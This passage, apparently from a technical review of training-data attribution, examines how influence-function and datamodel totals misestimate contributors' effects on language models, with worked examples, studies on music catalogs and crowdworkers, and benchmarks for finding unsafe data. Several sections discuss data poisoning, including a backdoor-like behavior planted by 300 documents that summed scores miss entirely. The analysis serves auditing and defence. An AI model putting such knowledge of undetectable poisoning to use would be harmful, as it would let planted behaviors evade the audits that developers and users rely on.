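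$$\text{predicted}=\frac{m}{n}\,(\theta^\star-\bar z_S),\qquad \text{actual}=\frac{m}{n-m}\,(\theta^\star-\bar z_S)$$

and the prediction is $(n-m)/n$ of the actual change, here 0.7.

More accurate scores for the single values would not close the gap, because a score for a single example measures only the effect of removing that example from the full set. Removing one 11 and recomputing lowers the mean by 0.78, and three times that is 2.33. Removing all three lowers the mean by 3.00, because the second removal lowers it by 0.97 and the third by 1.25. The drops grow because fewer values remain after each removal.

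This error can be large even for a contributor that supplied little of the corpus, because $n$ counts only the examples that affect the parameter in question. Suppose ten examples out of 1,000 affect $\theta$. If a contributor supplied three of those ten and nothing else, its share of the data is 0.3 percent, but its total is 30 percent too small. If it supplied nine of the ten, its total is a tenth of its actual effect. The error is therefore worst for a contributor that supplied nearly all the text on some subject, such as the hobby site that is almost the only source of a phrase.

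### A behavior that needs 250 documents

The total for a mean is too small but has the right sign. When a behavior appears only once the number of documents reaches a threshold, the total can be zero. Suppose a behavior is fully present in any model trained on at least 250 documents of a certain kind and absent from all other models, which simplifies what Souly and colleagues observed. One contributor supplied 300 such documents and nobody else supplied any. Removing any one of them leaves 299, so the behavior remains and each document's leave-one-out effect is zero. The contributor's total is therefore zero, even though removing all 300 documents eliminates the behavior.

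Testing somewhat larger groups of documents doesn't help, because the auditor could remove any 50 of the documents and see no change, while removing a 51st would end the behavior.

A datamodel fitted to single documents doesn't give a usable total either, because its coefficients depend on how much data each run leaves out, as they did for the attacker with ten accounts. If each run keeps a random half of the corpus, it typically contains 150 of the contributor's 300 documents, give or take 9, so the behavior never appears and all 300 coefficients are zero. If each run keeps five sixths of the corpus, it typically contains 250 of them, and the coefficients add up to nearly 19 times the full effect. Fitting one coefficient for the contributor's whole block of data avoids this problem.

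### The interactions that a sum omits

In both examples, the effect of one document depends on which others are present. For two documents $a$ and $b$, write $v(S)$ for the output of a model trained with the documents in $S$ and everyone else's data. Then

$$v(\{a,b\})-v(\emptyset)=\big[v(\{a\})-v(\emptyset)\big]+\big[v(\{b\})-v(\emptyset)\big]+c_{ab}$$

where the interaction $c_{ab}$ is whatever the two separate effects leave unexplained. It is positive if the documents reinforce each other and negative if they overlap. Three hundred documents have 44,850 pairs, each with its own interaction, and there are further terms for every group of three or more. A sum of single scores leaves all of them out.

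Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, give the exact size of the omission for datamodels. Let each training example be present in a run with probability $p$, and let $w_i$ be the coefficients of the best linear fit. The average effect of having the documents in a group $I$, compared with removing them all, is

$$p\sum_{i\in I}w_i\;-\sum_{I'\subseteq I,\;|I'|\ge2}(-1)^{|I'|}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{|I'|/2}\hat f_{I'}$$

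The first term is the familiar sum. The factor $p$ appears because removing an example changes nothing in a run that already lacked it. In the second term, $\hat f_{I'}$ measures the joint effect of the examples in $I'$ beyond what smaller subsets explain. With $p=0.9$, the factor in front of it is $3^{|I'|}$, so an interaction among ten documents is multiplied by 59,049. Even very weak interactions could in principle outweigh the sum. Saunshi and colleagues show that for a threshold like the one above, with most of the documents usually present, the group's effect can exceed the sum by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

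The choice of which output to measure also explains why such failures are less common in practice than the formula suggests. Ilyas and colleagues fitted their datamodels to a margin between logits, not to a probability. Suppose the threshold is gradual, so that the log-odds of the behavior (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence) are zero with 250 documents and rise by 0.1 with each further document. With 300 documents, the log-odds are 5 and the probability is 0.993. Removing one document lowers the probability by 0.0007, so the 300 individual effects add up to 0.21, but removing all the documents lowers it by 0.99. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 0.1, so the individual effects add up to 30, which is exactly the drop from 5 to $-25$ when all the documents are removed.

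Auditors should therefore add up effects on logits or log-odds wherever they can, then convert the total to a probability. The agreement here is perfect only because the example's log-odds rise in a straight line by assumption, and those of a real backdoor may not.

Saunshi and colleagues also propose a way to check whether effects add up for a given query without fitting a datamodel. The auditor trains pairs of models on random subsets with varying overlap and averages the product of their outputs. If effects add up, this average rises in a straight line as the overlap increases, and interactions make it curve. The number of models needed depends on the precision the auditor wants, not on the number of training examples. In a trial on 1,000 test examples, interactions accounted for less than a tenth of the outputs' mean square for almost half of the examples. The linear fit was worst where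 the models were undecided between two answers. But this check would miss the contributor with 300 documents if the auditor used random halves, because models trained on those halves would never show the behavior.

### Groups of up to a quarter of the data

These examples suggest that contributor totals might be useless in practice. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, deliberately choosing groups that would make the estimates inaccurate. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets with between 1,800 and 55,000 examples: hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built about 1,700 groups containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the examples. Some groups shared a feature, a class or a similar gradient, and some were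 random. Most consisted of examples that strongly influenced one test example in the same direction, because those should act together. They then retrained the model without each group.

The totals ranked the groups well. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 across the datasets and three measures of behavior: the prediction on a test example, the loss on that example, and the loss on the removed examples. But the predicted effects were often far from the actual size, and nearly always too small.

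The estimate was not reliably too small when removing a group lowered the loss on a test example. The loss curves upward, so a straight-line estimate exaggerates any fall in it, which counteracts the usual underestimation. In the kettle example, if the auditor measures behavior by the loss on the correct reply, removing the contributors who caused the nonsense would lower that loss, so their totals could be too large or too small.

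### Why the ranking usually survives, and when it doesn't

Koh and colleagues trace most of the error to the curvature. Let $g_S$ be the sum of the group's gradients, $H$ the curvature summed over the whole training set, and $H_S$ the group's part of it. Adding up influence functions gives the first expression below, and one step of Newton's method, a standard technique for finding a minimum, gives the second:

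$$\nabla B^\top H^{-1}g_S\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla B^\top (H-H_S)^{-1}g_S$$

The sum uses the curvature of all the data, including the data the auditor is removing, while the Newton step uses only the curvature of the data that remains. For the ten numbers, $g_S=-21$, $H=10$ and $H_S=3$, so the sum gives $-21/10=-2.1$ and the Newton step gives the correct $-21/(10-3)=-3$. The Newton step was also close to the actual effect in most of the logistic regressions. But it requires a new inverse for each contributor, whereas the sum uses the same one for all of them.

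If a group consists of identical examples, the Newton step is the sum of their scores multiplied by $1/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the fraction of the curvature in that example's direction that comes from the group. This factor is 1.43 for the three values out of ten and 10 for nine out of ten. A ranking by totals is correct as long as $r$ is similar for all the groups, but it can fail if one contributor dominates its subject and another doesn't.

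Suppose the behavior measure is the sum of two parameters, and each parameter is the mean of the values that affect it. Contributor A supplied values of 1 for the first parameter and contributor B supplied values of 2 for the second. Everyone else supplied zeros.

| Contributor | Examples supplied | Estimated total | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of the 10 that affect the first parameter | 0.09 | 0.90 |
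| B | 10 of the 100 that affect the second parameter | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The totals put B first with twice A's score, but A's actual effect is four and a half times B's.

Koh and colleagues built a dataset with the same flaw, in which a small total could go with either a small or a large effect. In artificial data, they also found pairs of examples for which the sum and the Newton step had opposite signs. The two estimates then move the parameters in different directions, so rescaling the sum can't correct it.

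Regularization, a penalty on large parameters, limits the damage because it adds curvature that doesn't depend on any contributor. In the experiments, stronger regularization generally improved the correlation. But the amounts that Koh and colleagues used were too small to guarantee good rankings, and they don't know why the rankings were still good on all five datasets. The groups in those experiments may have had similar values of $r$. An auditor looking for a contributor with an outsized effect can't assume that the contributors' values are similar.

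### Labeling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues then applied the totals to two datasets with real contributors. The contributors to the first were 28 labeling functions, short rules that label sentences automatically. Each rule could mark a sentence as stating that a chemical causes a disease or as not stating it, but never both, and could also abstain. When several rules labeled the same sentence, the researchers made one copy of the sentence for each rule and divided its weight equally among the copies.

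The totals ranked the rules in almost the same order as their actual effects. A rule's influence rose with the number of sentences it had labeled but, surprisingly, not with its accuracy. This is partly because removing a rule that gave thousands of positive labels changes the balance between the two classes, which makes the model better at recognizing negative sentences and worse at recognizing positive ones, whether or not the labels were accurate.

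The second dataset was MultiNLI, for which 380 crowdworkers wrote 392,702 examples. For each example, a worker read a sentence and wrote another that agreed with it, contradicted it or did neither. The rank correlation between totals and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence, even though one person had written 35,000 of them, about 9 percent of the dataset. Workers who improved the model on fiction and face-to-face conversation tended to make it worse on travel writing and government documents, and vice versa.

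An auditor who used only document counts to rank contributors by influence would therefore have done fairly well on the dataset with labeling rules, but hardly better than chance on the one with crowdworkers.

All of these models are convex, which means their loss curves upward everywhere and, with regularization, has a single lowest point. Retraining always leads back to that point, so seed noise and unfinished training, which are major problems in neural networks, don't affect the results. The MultiNLI model was also weak. It used only the average of each sentence's word vectors and chose the right one of three answers 50.4 percent of the time. Koh and colleagues left open whether neural networks would show the same pattern.

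### Members whose effects cancel

A contributor's total can be near zero because none of their examples affected the behavior, or because half of them strongly supported it and the other half opposed it. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies the second case and offers a correction for it.

Cancellation is misleading when the estimates for the two parts aren't equally accurate, because the actual effects then don't cancel. Suppose contributor C supplied A's nine examples for the first parameter and ten of the 100 for the second, each with a value of $-1$. The estimates for the two parts are 0.09 and $-0.09$, so C's total is zero. The actual effects are 0.90 and $-0.10$, so C's influence is 0.80.

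Choi and colleagues measure how much disagreement a total conceals by half the variance of the members' scores:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\in S}\big(\mathcal I(z_i)\big)$$

An auditor who has the scores can compute the variance directly. To test whether it predicts error in the total, researchers removed random groups of examples from the training data of three models and correlated the variance with the total's squared error. For groups of 1 percent of the data, the median rank correlation was 0.87 for a logistic regression, 0.70 for a small network trained on handwritten digits and 0.53 for ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. For groups of half the data, it was below 0.15 in all three. The variance is therefore a reasonable warning sign for contributors of modest size but nearly useless for very large ones.

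The correction treats a group as several clusters with separate weights:

1. Divide the group's examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
2. Calculate the usual predicted shift of the parameters for each cluster.
3. Choose a weight for each shift, using an objective that takes account of the curvature lost when the group is removed.
4. Multiply the shifts by their weights, add them and read off the change in the behavior measure.

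For C, the weights are 10 and 1.11, and the corrected total is 0.80, which is correct. Using only one cluster would not have helped, because any multiple of zero is zero.

Choi and colleagues used $R^2$ to judge sizes as well as ranks. It is 1 for perfect predictions and falls when they are on the wrong scale. The correction with a single cluster, which only rescales the plain sum, improved $R^2$ on all three models. A second cluster raised it further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for the logistic regression with 30 percent of the data removed, from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet-9 with 1 percent removed, and from 0.993 to 0.995 for the handwritten digits with 10 percent removed. Clustering by plain distance between gradients worked about as well as a more elaborate method that accounted for curvature, and took 0.3 seconds instead of 59.

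The gains from the second cluster are small, and the setting was favorable. The groups were random, so each resembled the training set, and rescaling the plain sum could correct much of its error. The experiments also used the PBRF, the adjusted model that influence functions approximate, as the reference instead of a retrained model. A contributor's data are more one-sided than a random sample, so the correction might help more with real contributors, but these experiments don't test that.

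The clusters are useful even without the correction. In one group of handwritten digits, the two clusters pushed the model's loss on several digits in opposite directions. An auditor who finds such a split within a data vendor's contribution could recommend keeping only one cluster.

### Leaving out one music catalog at a time

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested totals directly on generative models in *What's a Credit Worth?* to find out whether a music company could pay artists according to attribution scores. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a model that produces audio by gradually removing noise, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. Then they fine-tuned it 22 more times, leaving out a different artist's catalog each time.

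The full model generated 200 clips. An artist's actual effect on a clip was how much higher the loss on that clip was for the model trained without the artist's catalog. For comparison, the team computed scores with EK-FAC and with D-TRAK, a relative of TRAK that also compares projected gradients, and summed them for each catalog.

| Result | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation across artists | 0.050 | 0.054 |
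| Average ordinary correlation across artists | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Artists with a reversed relationship | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Typical scale of scores relative to actual effects | 7,966 | 5.25 |

For a given clip, the order of the 22 totals was almost uncorrelated with the order of the actual effects. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the rank correlations barely exclude zero. The ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to large effects, was somewhat stronger.

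For the third row, Zhang and colleagues checked whether each artist's total was higher for the clips on which that artist's actual effect was larger. The total tended to be lower on those clips for six of the 22 artists under EK-FAC and three under D-TRAK. If the scores were unrelated to the actual effects, this would happen for about 11 artists, so both methods did better than chance, but most of the individual correlations were too uncertain to tell apart from zero. One artist on whom the methods disagreed was a classical musician whose 31 tracks were the most uniform in genre, which might be expected to make them the easiest to trace.

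In the last row, two methods with nearly the same rank correlation differ about 1,500-fold in scale. If a company paid a fixed amount per point, its choice of method would affect the payments far more than anything the artists had done. The company could divide each artist's scores by the right factor, but Zhang and colleagues obtained those factors from the retrained models that the scores were supposed to replace. A factor estimated on a few artists would not work for the rest, because for some of them even its sign is different.

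A second experiment used a model that generates melodies and harmonies as symbols. The model was fine-tuned on songs by 100 artists, again leaving out one artist at a time. The correlations were in the same range. LoGra clearly outperformed TRAK, and their scores differed in scale by a factor of about ten trillion.

The attribution methods may not be to blame for all of this. Each of the 23 audio models came from a single fine-tuning run, so seed noise in the actual effects would lower the correlation even for a perfect method. Leaving out a catalog raised the loss in 97.6 percent of the 4,400 combinations of artist and clip, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the measurements are sound. But the full model had generated the clips, and another model might well have a higher loss on them even if it had trained on the same catalogs. A second full model with a different seed would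 show how much of the rise comes from that.

The comparison with the crowdworkers, where the correlation was about 0.8, is also not quite fair. Koh and colleagues measured effects on the loss over a whole test set, which averages out much of the noise, while Zhang and colleagues ranked the artists separately for each clip. A monthly payment would depend on totals over a month of clips, which may be more accurate than totals for a single clip. But these results would not justify paying an artist for a particular song.

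### Ranking, payment and limits

Contributor totals are safest to use for deciding whom to examine first. The auditor should not rank contributors by total alone, because errors in the scores also add up. Suppose every score has an independent random error of 1 unit. Independent errors grow with the square root of their number, so the total for a web archive with 4 million documents has an error of about 2,000 units. A contributor with 250 documents, each with a true score of 5, has a total of 1,250 and could easily rank below an archive that had no effect on the model. Dividing each total by the square root of the number of documents gives about 1 for the archive and 79 for the small contributor. Errors in the same direction add up faster than independent ones, so the auditor should also check each contributor's highest individual scores and the variance of scores within each contributor.

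Payment requires accurate sizes and signs as well as a good ranking. Zhang and colleagues work out how much of an artist's pay should depend on the scores. With $\hat a_j$ for artist $j$'s score and $a_j^*$ for the actual effect, they define how informative the score is and derive a royalty rate from it:

$$q_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a_j,a_j^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat a_j)},\qquad \rho_j=\frac{q_j}{\alpha_j}\quad\text{(kept between 0 and 1)}$$

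The number $\alpha_j$ is larger for artists who dislike unpredictable income more. When a score is noisy, $q_j$ is small and most of the pay should be a fixed fee. At $\alpha_j=2$, after correcting for scale, none of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for royalties to be the better arrangement. Halving the loss from imprecise scores would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher. The royalty formula also applies only if someone wants pay to follow contribution. In the same model, a company that cares only about profit pays a flat fee however good the scores are, because it would otherwise have to compensate artists for the risk.

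Another problem with paying by totals is that a few training items often score highly for almost every output, typically because their gradients are large (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*). Their owners would collect part of the payment for every song, whatever it sounded like. Han and colleagues split each score into the item's average over all outputs, its average over a cluster of related outputs, and the remainder for the single output. In four music models, they found the first two parts under every attribution method they tried. A company could pay for the parts separately, but it would have to decide whether an item that affects every song slightly deserves more than one that shaped a single song. Sums of influence scores do suit payment better than Shapley values in one respect, because nobody gains by splitting a fixed collection between two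 accounts. The split changes neither the model nor the sum of the scores.

Totals are least suitable for enforcing limits on influence. Suppose the retailer decides that no contributor may raise the rate of nonsensical replies by more than one percentage point. A total above the limit is a good reason to investigate, but a total below it is little evidence that the contributor complies, because sums usually underestimate the effect of removal and the contributor with 300 documents could have a total of zero.

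For data that the retailer has not yet accepted, the straight-line estimate is too high instead of too low. Adding three values of 11 to seven values of 1 raises the mean by 3, but the estimate is 4.3. An estimate made before training on the new data therefore errs on the side of caution when effects grow smoothly. It still misses effects that appear only past a threshold, since the first of 300 planted documents has no effect on the model either.

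## How well the scores hold up in large language models

Adding up scores is useful only if the scores are roughly right, and researchers have doubted that they are for large networks since at least 2020. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence functions on networks of several depths and widths, with data ranging from flower measurements to ImageNet photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks such as LeNet, often wrong in deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise at the scale of ImageNet. Their quality also varied with weight decay (a pull toward smaller parameters during training), the method for approximating the curvature, and the choice of test example. The variation between test examples makes auditing harder because an auditor can't choose the query.

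Some of the fragility may come from how the estimates are tested. Basu and colleagues found them fairly accurate on LeNet, but when Bae and colleagues retrained a LeNet from scratch, the correlation was only 0.12. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) returns to the earlier experiments to look for the cause. It starts with models that meet the convexity assumption and examines the metrics and procedures used to judge the estimates.

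In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They gave three causes: approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient introduces large errors in models of this size, fine-tuning may not have converged, and, most fundamentally in their view, a change in the parameters does not necessarily come with a change in the model's behavior.

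Approximation error occurs even in tiny models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* compared several methods with a slow iterative solution of the same equation, using a language model with about 1.6 million parameters. Across 500 candidates, the correlation with that solution's ranking was 0.61 for EK-FAC, 0.22 for a plain gradient product, and 0.01 for TRAK. Whether the model was trained to convergence matters less now, because the PBRF and the methods that follow a training run don't assume that it was.

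The objection about parameters and behavior is harder to settle, because it still applies wherever the loss is a poor substitute for the behavior. An influence function multiplies the predicted parameter shift by the gradient of the behavior measure, so it does not treat every shift as equally important. MAGIC's near-perfect predictions for a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model show that an exact derivative can predict changes in loss. But a change in the loss on one harmful reply does not mean that the model will stop giving harmful replies.

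### Formulas that assume the wrong optimizer

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied the errors of methods that follow the training run. As a reference, they removed one example from one training step and replayed the run to the end with everything else unchanged. This is a narrower test than removing a contributor, but seed noise does not affect the result.

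Suppose the run has $T$ steps and used example $z$ at step $s$. If the developer trained with plain gradient descent, removing $z$ from that step would change the loss on query $q$ by approximately

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $t$. Each factor in the product describes what one later step does to the disturbance that the removal caused. In the earlier run on the values 4 and 10, the single later step had a factor of $1-0.5=0.5$, which is the halving that TracIn missed.

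Deng and colleagues group the errors by source. Config-level errors occur when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developer used. Algorithm-level errors come from approximations such as replacing a curved response with a straight line. System-level errors, such as rounding, also affect retraining and were small in their experiments.

An auditor with a complete training log can reproduce the batches, their order and the learning rates, but the optimizer requires a different formula. Developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a parameter with usually tiny gradients can move about as far in one step as one with usually large gradients.

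This can reverse a ranking. Suppose typical gradients are 0.01 for one parameter and 1 for another, and the query's gradient is $(10, 1)$. Document A has the gradient $(0.01, 1)$ and document B has $(0, 2)$. Their plain dot products with the query's gradient are 1.1 and 2, so B ranks first. If we divide each entry of the documents' gradients by its typical size, as AdamW roughly does, A's product becomes 11 and B's stays at 2, so A ranks first. If few documents train the parameters with small typical gradients, the plain formula will tend to underrate small contributors with unusual text.

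The correction, AdamW-influence, introduces the disturbance into the gradient at step $s$ and follows it through both running averages and the parameters. The table shows rank correlations with the replayed runs at the highest and lowest learning rates tested for each model.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
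| Small network, handwritten digits | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on WikiText-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on Alpaca | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

In the language models, using the right optimizer raised the correlation by roughly 75 to 100 percent, but it was still only 0.276 for the 1-billion-parameter model at the higher learning rate. A higher learning rate means larger steps, which take the model further from the point where the straight-line approximation is accurate. An auditor can't lower the learning rate of a run that has already finished.

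The error also accumulates over the training steps that follow the example. On handwritten digits, the ranking within a batch was nearly perfect for batches near the end of training, even at the highest learning rate, but worse for earlier batches. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, which would spread this error across contributors. But if all of a contributor's text came early in training, its scores would be among the least reliable.

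Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error of each score without retraining. The estimated error grows with the learning rate and with the square of how far an example moves the parameters. An example that moves them twice as far has about twice the score but four times the error, so an audit would have the largest relative errors on the examples with the largest effects. In tests on two small image classifiers, the rankings of examples by estimated and actual error had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89. Deng and colleagues did not test the estimate on a language model.

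### How far back an exact derivative is useful

MAGIC avoids the optimizer mismatch by differentiating through the actual training updates. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested whether it also works for pretraining. They trained two GPT-2-style models from scratch, one with 86 million parameters on 1 billion tokens and one with 152 million parameters on 3 billion tokens. Half of each corpus was web text and half was generated arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal explanations, and traces of computer code. They trained the models on multiplying and then adding, tested them on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, and used the loss on the answers as the behavior measure.

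The calculation failed for the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, and nearly 45 percent of the scores were infinite or undefined. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with every step backward. Even at 0.4 percent, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the run, and the usual 32-bit number format can't hold anything much above $10^{38}$. The growth may come from the product in the formula above, because a factor is greater than 1 where the curvature is negative, and multiplying thousands of such factors gives an enormous number.

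Capping the derivative at each step made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from only 12 random removals. A standard 95 percent confidence interval around 0.22 would run from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the scores could be useless or moderately accurate.

Over short stretches of training, MAGIC worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from four points in the 152-million-parameter model's training, when it could solve 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems. From each point they trained it for 100 more steps on new text and scored only that text. They repeated those steps 48 times, each time leaving out a different random 1 percent of the text. The median LDS was 0.86 when the model had just begun to solve problems and 0.99 at the other three points.

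In the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps with 256 blocks of text per step, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Accuracy also collapsed with small batches, but the amount of text was fixed, so smaller batches meant more steps. The experiment can't show whether the batch size or the number of steps caused the failure.

Lee and colleagues also ranked the text by a simple gradient product at the start of six of the stretches. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same removals. But the gradient product's lists looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful text and web pages among the most harmful, so an auditor who judged them by appearance would probably have accepted them.

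The successful tests cover only 100 extra training steps from a saved checkpoint, with larger batches than the original run of 91,553 steps. For the retailer, such a calculation might cover a short period of fine-tuning but would not trace a fault back through pretraining.

The rankings also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same text in runs with different batch sizes, optimizers or damping, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. The scores can still be right, because MAGIC makes predictions about one particular run. But an auditor can't confirm a list of suspicious documents by training with another seed and checking whether the same documents appear.

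Results for whole formats were more stable, and they are directly relevant to using contributor totals. Lee and colleagues trained copies of the 152-million-parameter model, each without one format, using three seeds per format. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of random text. It solved 126 without the isolated facts, 139 without the code traces, and about 144 without the verbal explanations.

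The worked examples had an average score close to zero, even though removing them eliminated the skill. If each format had come from a different contributor, the totals would have given little sign of which contributor's text the skill depended on. The extreme scores were more informative. Worked examples were 2.6 times as common in the most helpful 5 percent of text as in the text overall, and 2.4 times as common in the most harmful 5 percent. Ranking the four formats by their presence in the most helpful text gave the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy fell when each was removed, although two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also had the same layout as the test problems, so removing them took away practice with the layout as well as the arithmetic.

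### Methods that rank the same documents differently

An auditor might look for agreement among several methods to gain confidence in the scores. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods in four groups, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, a separate embedding model (which turns a text's meaning into a list of numbers), or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters separately on each of five datasets, then applied every method to 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

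Rankings from gradients and embeddings had almost no correlation. Even within the gradient group, the full ranking from a gradient product had a negligible correlation with the ranking after a curvature correction was added. Schoenegger and Roth then used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods were in the same group. The only pairs from different groups to exceed 0.65 consisted of a method based on shared words and one based on embeddings.

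They conclude that two methods can agree about pairs of documents even when their full rankings don't correlate. But their test fits a separate formula for every query, with a single weight that may be negative, so the formula can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the two methods give similar orders for some queries and nearly opposite orders for others. An auditor who swapped one method for the other could accuse the contributor whose text had counteracted the fault.

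Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any model without the highly ranked documents, so the comparison doesn't show which methods are right.

### How much simpler methods can do

*DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models, compares attribution with simpler methods on practical tasks. For one task, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and used each method to look for the unsafe examples. In a harder version, the ordinary data included refusals of unsafe requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style but teach the opposite behavior.

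The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the safe ones. For a random ranking, it is close to the share of examples that are unsafe, which here is below 0.01.

| Method | Model | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal activations | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
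| Gradient product | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Similarity of internal activations | Llama 3.2-1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| EK-FAC | Llama 3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard | Separate classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

LESS compares gradients after rescaling them to suit the Adam family of optimizers. WildGuard, a language model that other researchers trained to recognize unsafe text, doesn't use the model under audit. The gradient methods did far better than chance, but comparing internal activations did better still and took less computation. When the data included refusals, every attribution method wrongly flagged many of them, while WildGuard's score hardly changed. In a real audit, the same mistake could lead someone to accuse a vendor that had supplied text to make the model safer.

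Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting text, for example Microsoft with Google, so that a method could not succeed just by finding shared words. For the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity placed 63 percent of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 31 percent for keyword search. Similarity of internal activations did equally well, so the result does not show that gradients are necessary.

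For choosing fine-tuning data, LESS and gradient similarity required about 11 times as much computation as random selection, and on the same 8-billion-parameter model neither beat random selection's average on any of three benchmarks. In pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model, data chosen by a classifier of educational value gave the best average score, with only 1.07 times the baseline computation. The methods' averages were close, ranging from 49.8 to 50.6 percent at the later of two checkpoints.

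Most of these results don't measure realized influence, because an example can be unsafe without having changed the model. Jiao and colleagues did retrain models without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, and the models became safer. A method can therefore help clean a dataset even if its scores are poor estimates of each example's effect.

Removing whole documents doesn't always work as well. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank documents by their influence on toxic replies from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1 billion tokens. Leaving out the top 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Leaving out half reduced it by 33 percent but raised perplexity by 21 percent.

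Common function words and isolated unusual tokens in harmless documents raised many of the scores. When Coalson's team corrected for this and penalized only the 2 percent of tokens most closely linked to toxicity, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. An auditor who sees a high score for a whole document should therefore check which passage produced it before drawing conclusions about the contributor.

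### Pretraining data after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the pretrained model, so scores for that model may not describe the assistant that the retailer uses. A simple remedy is to compute the gradients of the pretraining text on the finished assistant. This is possible if both models have the same kind of output, but these gradients differ from the ones the model learned from during pretraining.

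The multi-stage influence function connects the two stages by treating fine-tuning as a search that stays close to the pretrained parameters $\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}$:

$$\theta^{\mathrm{ft}}=\arg\min_\theta\;L_{\mathrm{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the average loss on the fine-tuning data and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the parameters are tied to their old values. The gradient of this objective is zero at $\theta^{\mathrm{ft}}$. Differentiating that condition shows how a small shift in the pretrained parameters carries over to the fine-tuned ones:

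$$\frac{d\theta^{\mathrm{ft}}}{d\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}}=\alpha\,(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}$$

The ordinary influence function gives the shift that a pretraining example $z$ causes in $\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}$. Putting the two together gives its influence on the behavior of the fine-tuned model:

$$\mathcal I(z)=-\alpha\,\nabla B(\theta^{\mathrm{ft}})^\top(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{\mathrm{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{pt}}(z;\theta^{\mathrm{pt}})$$

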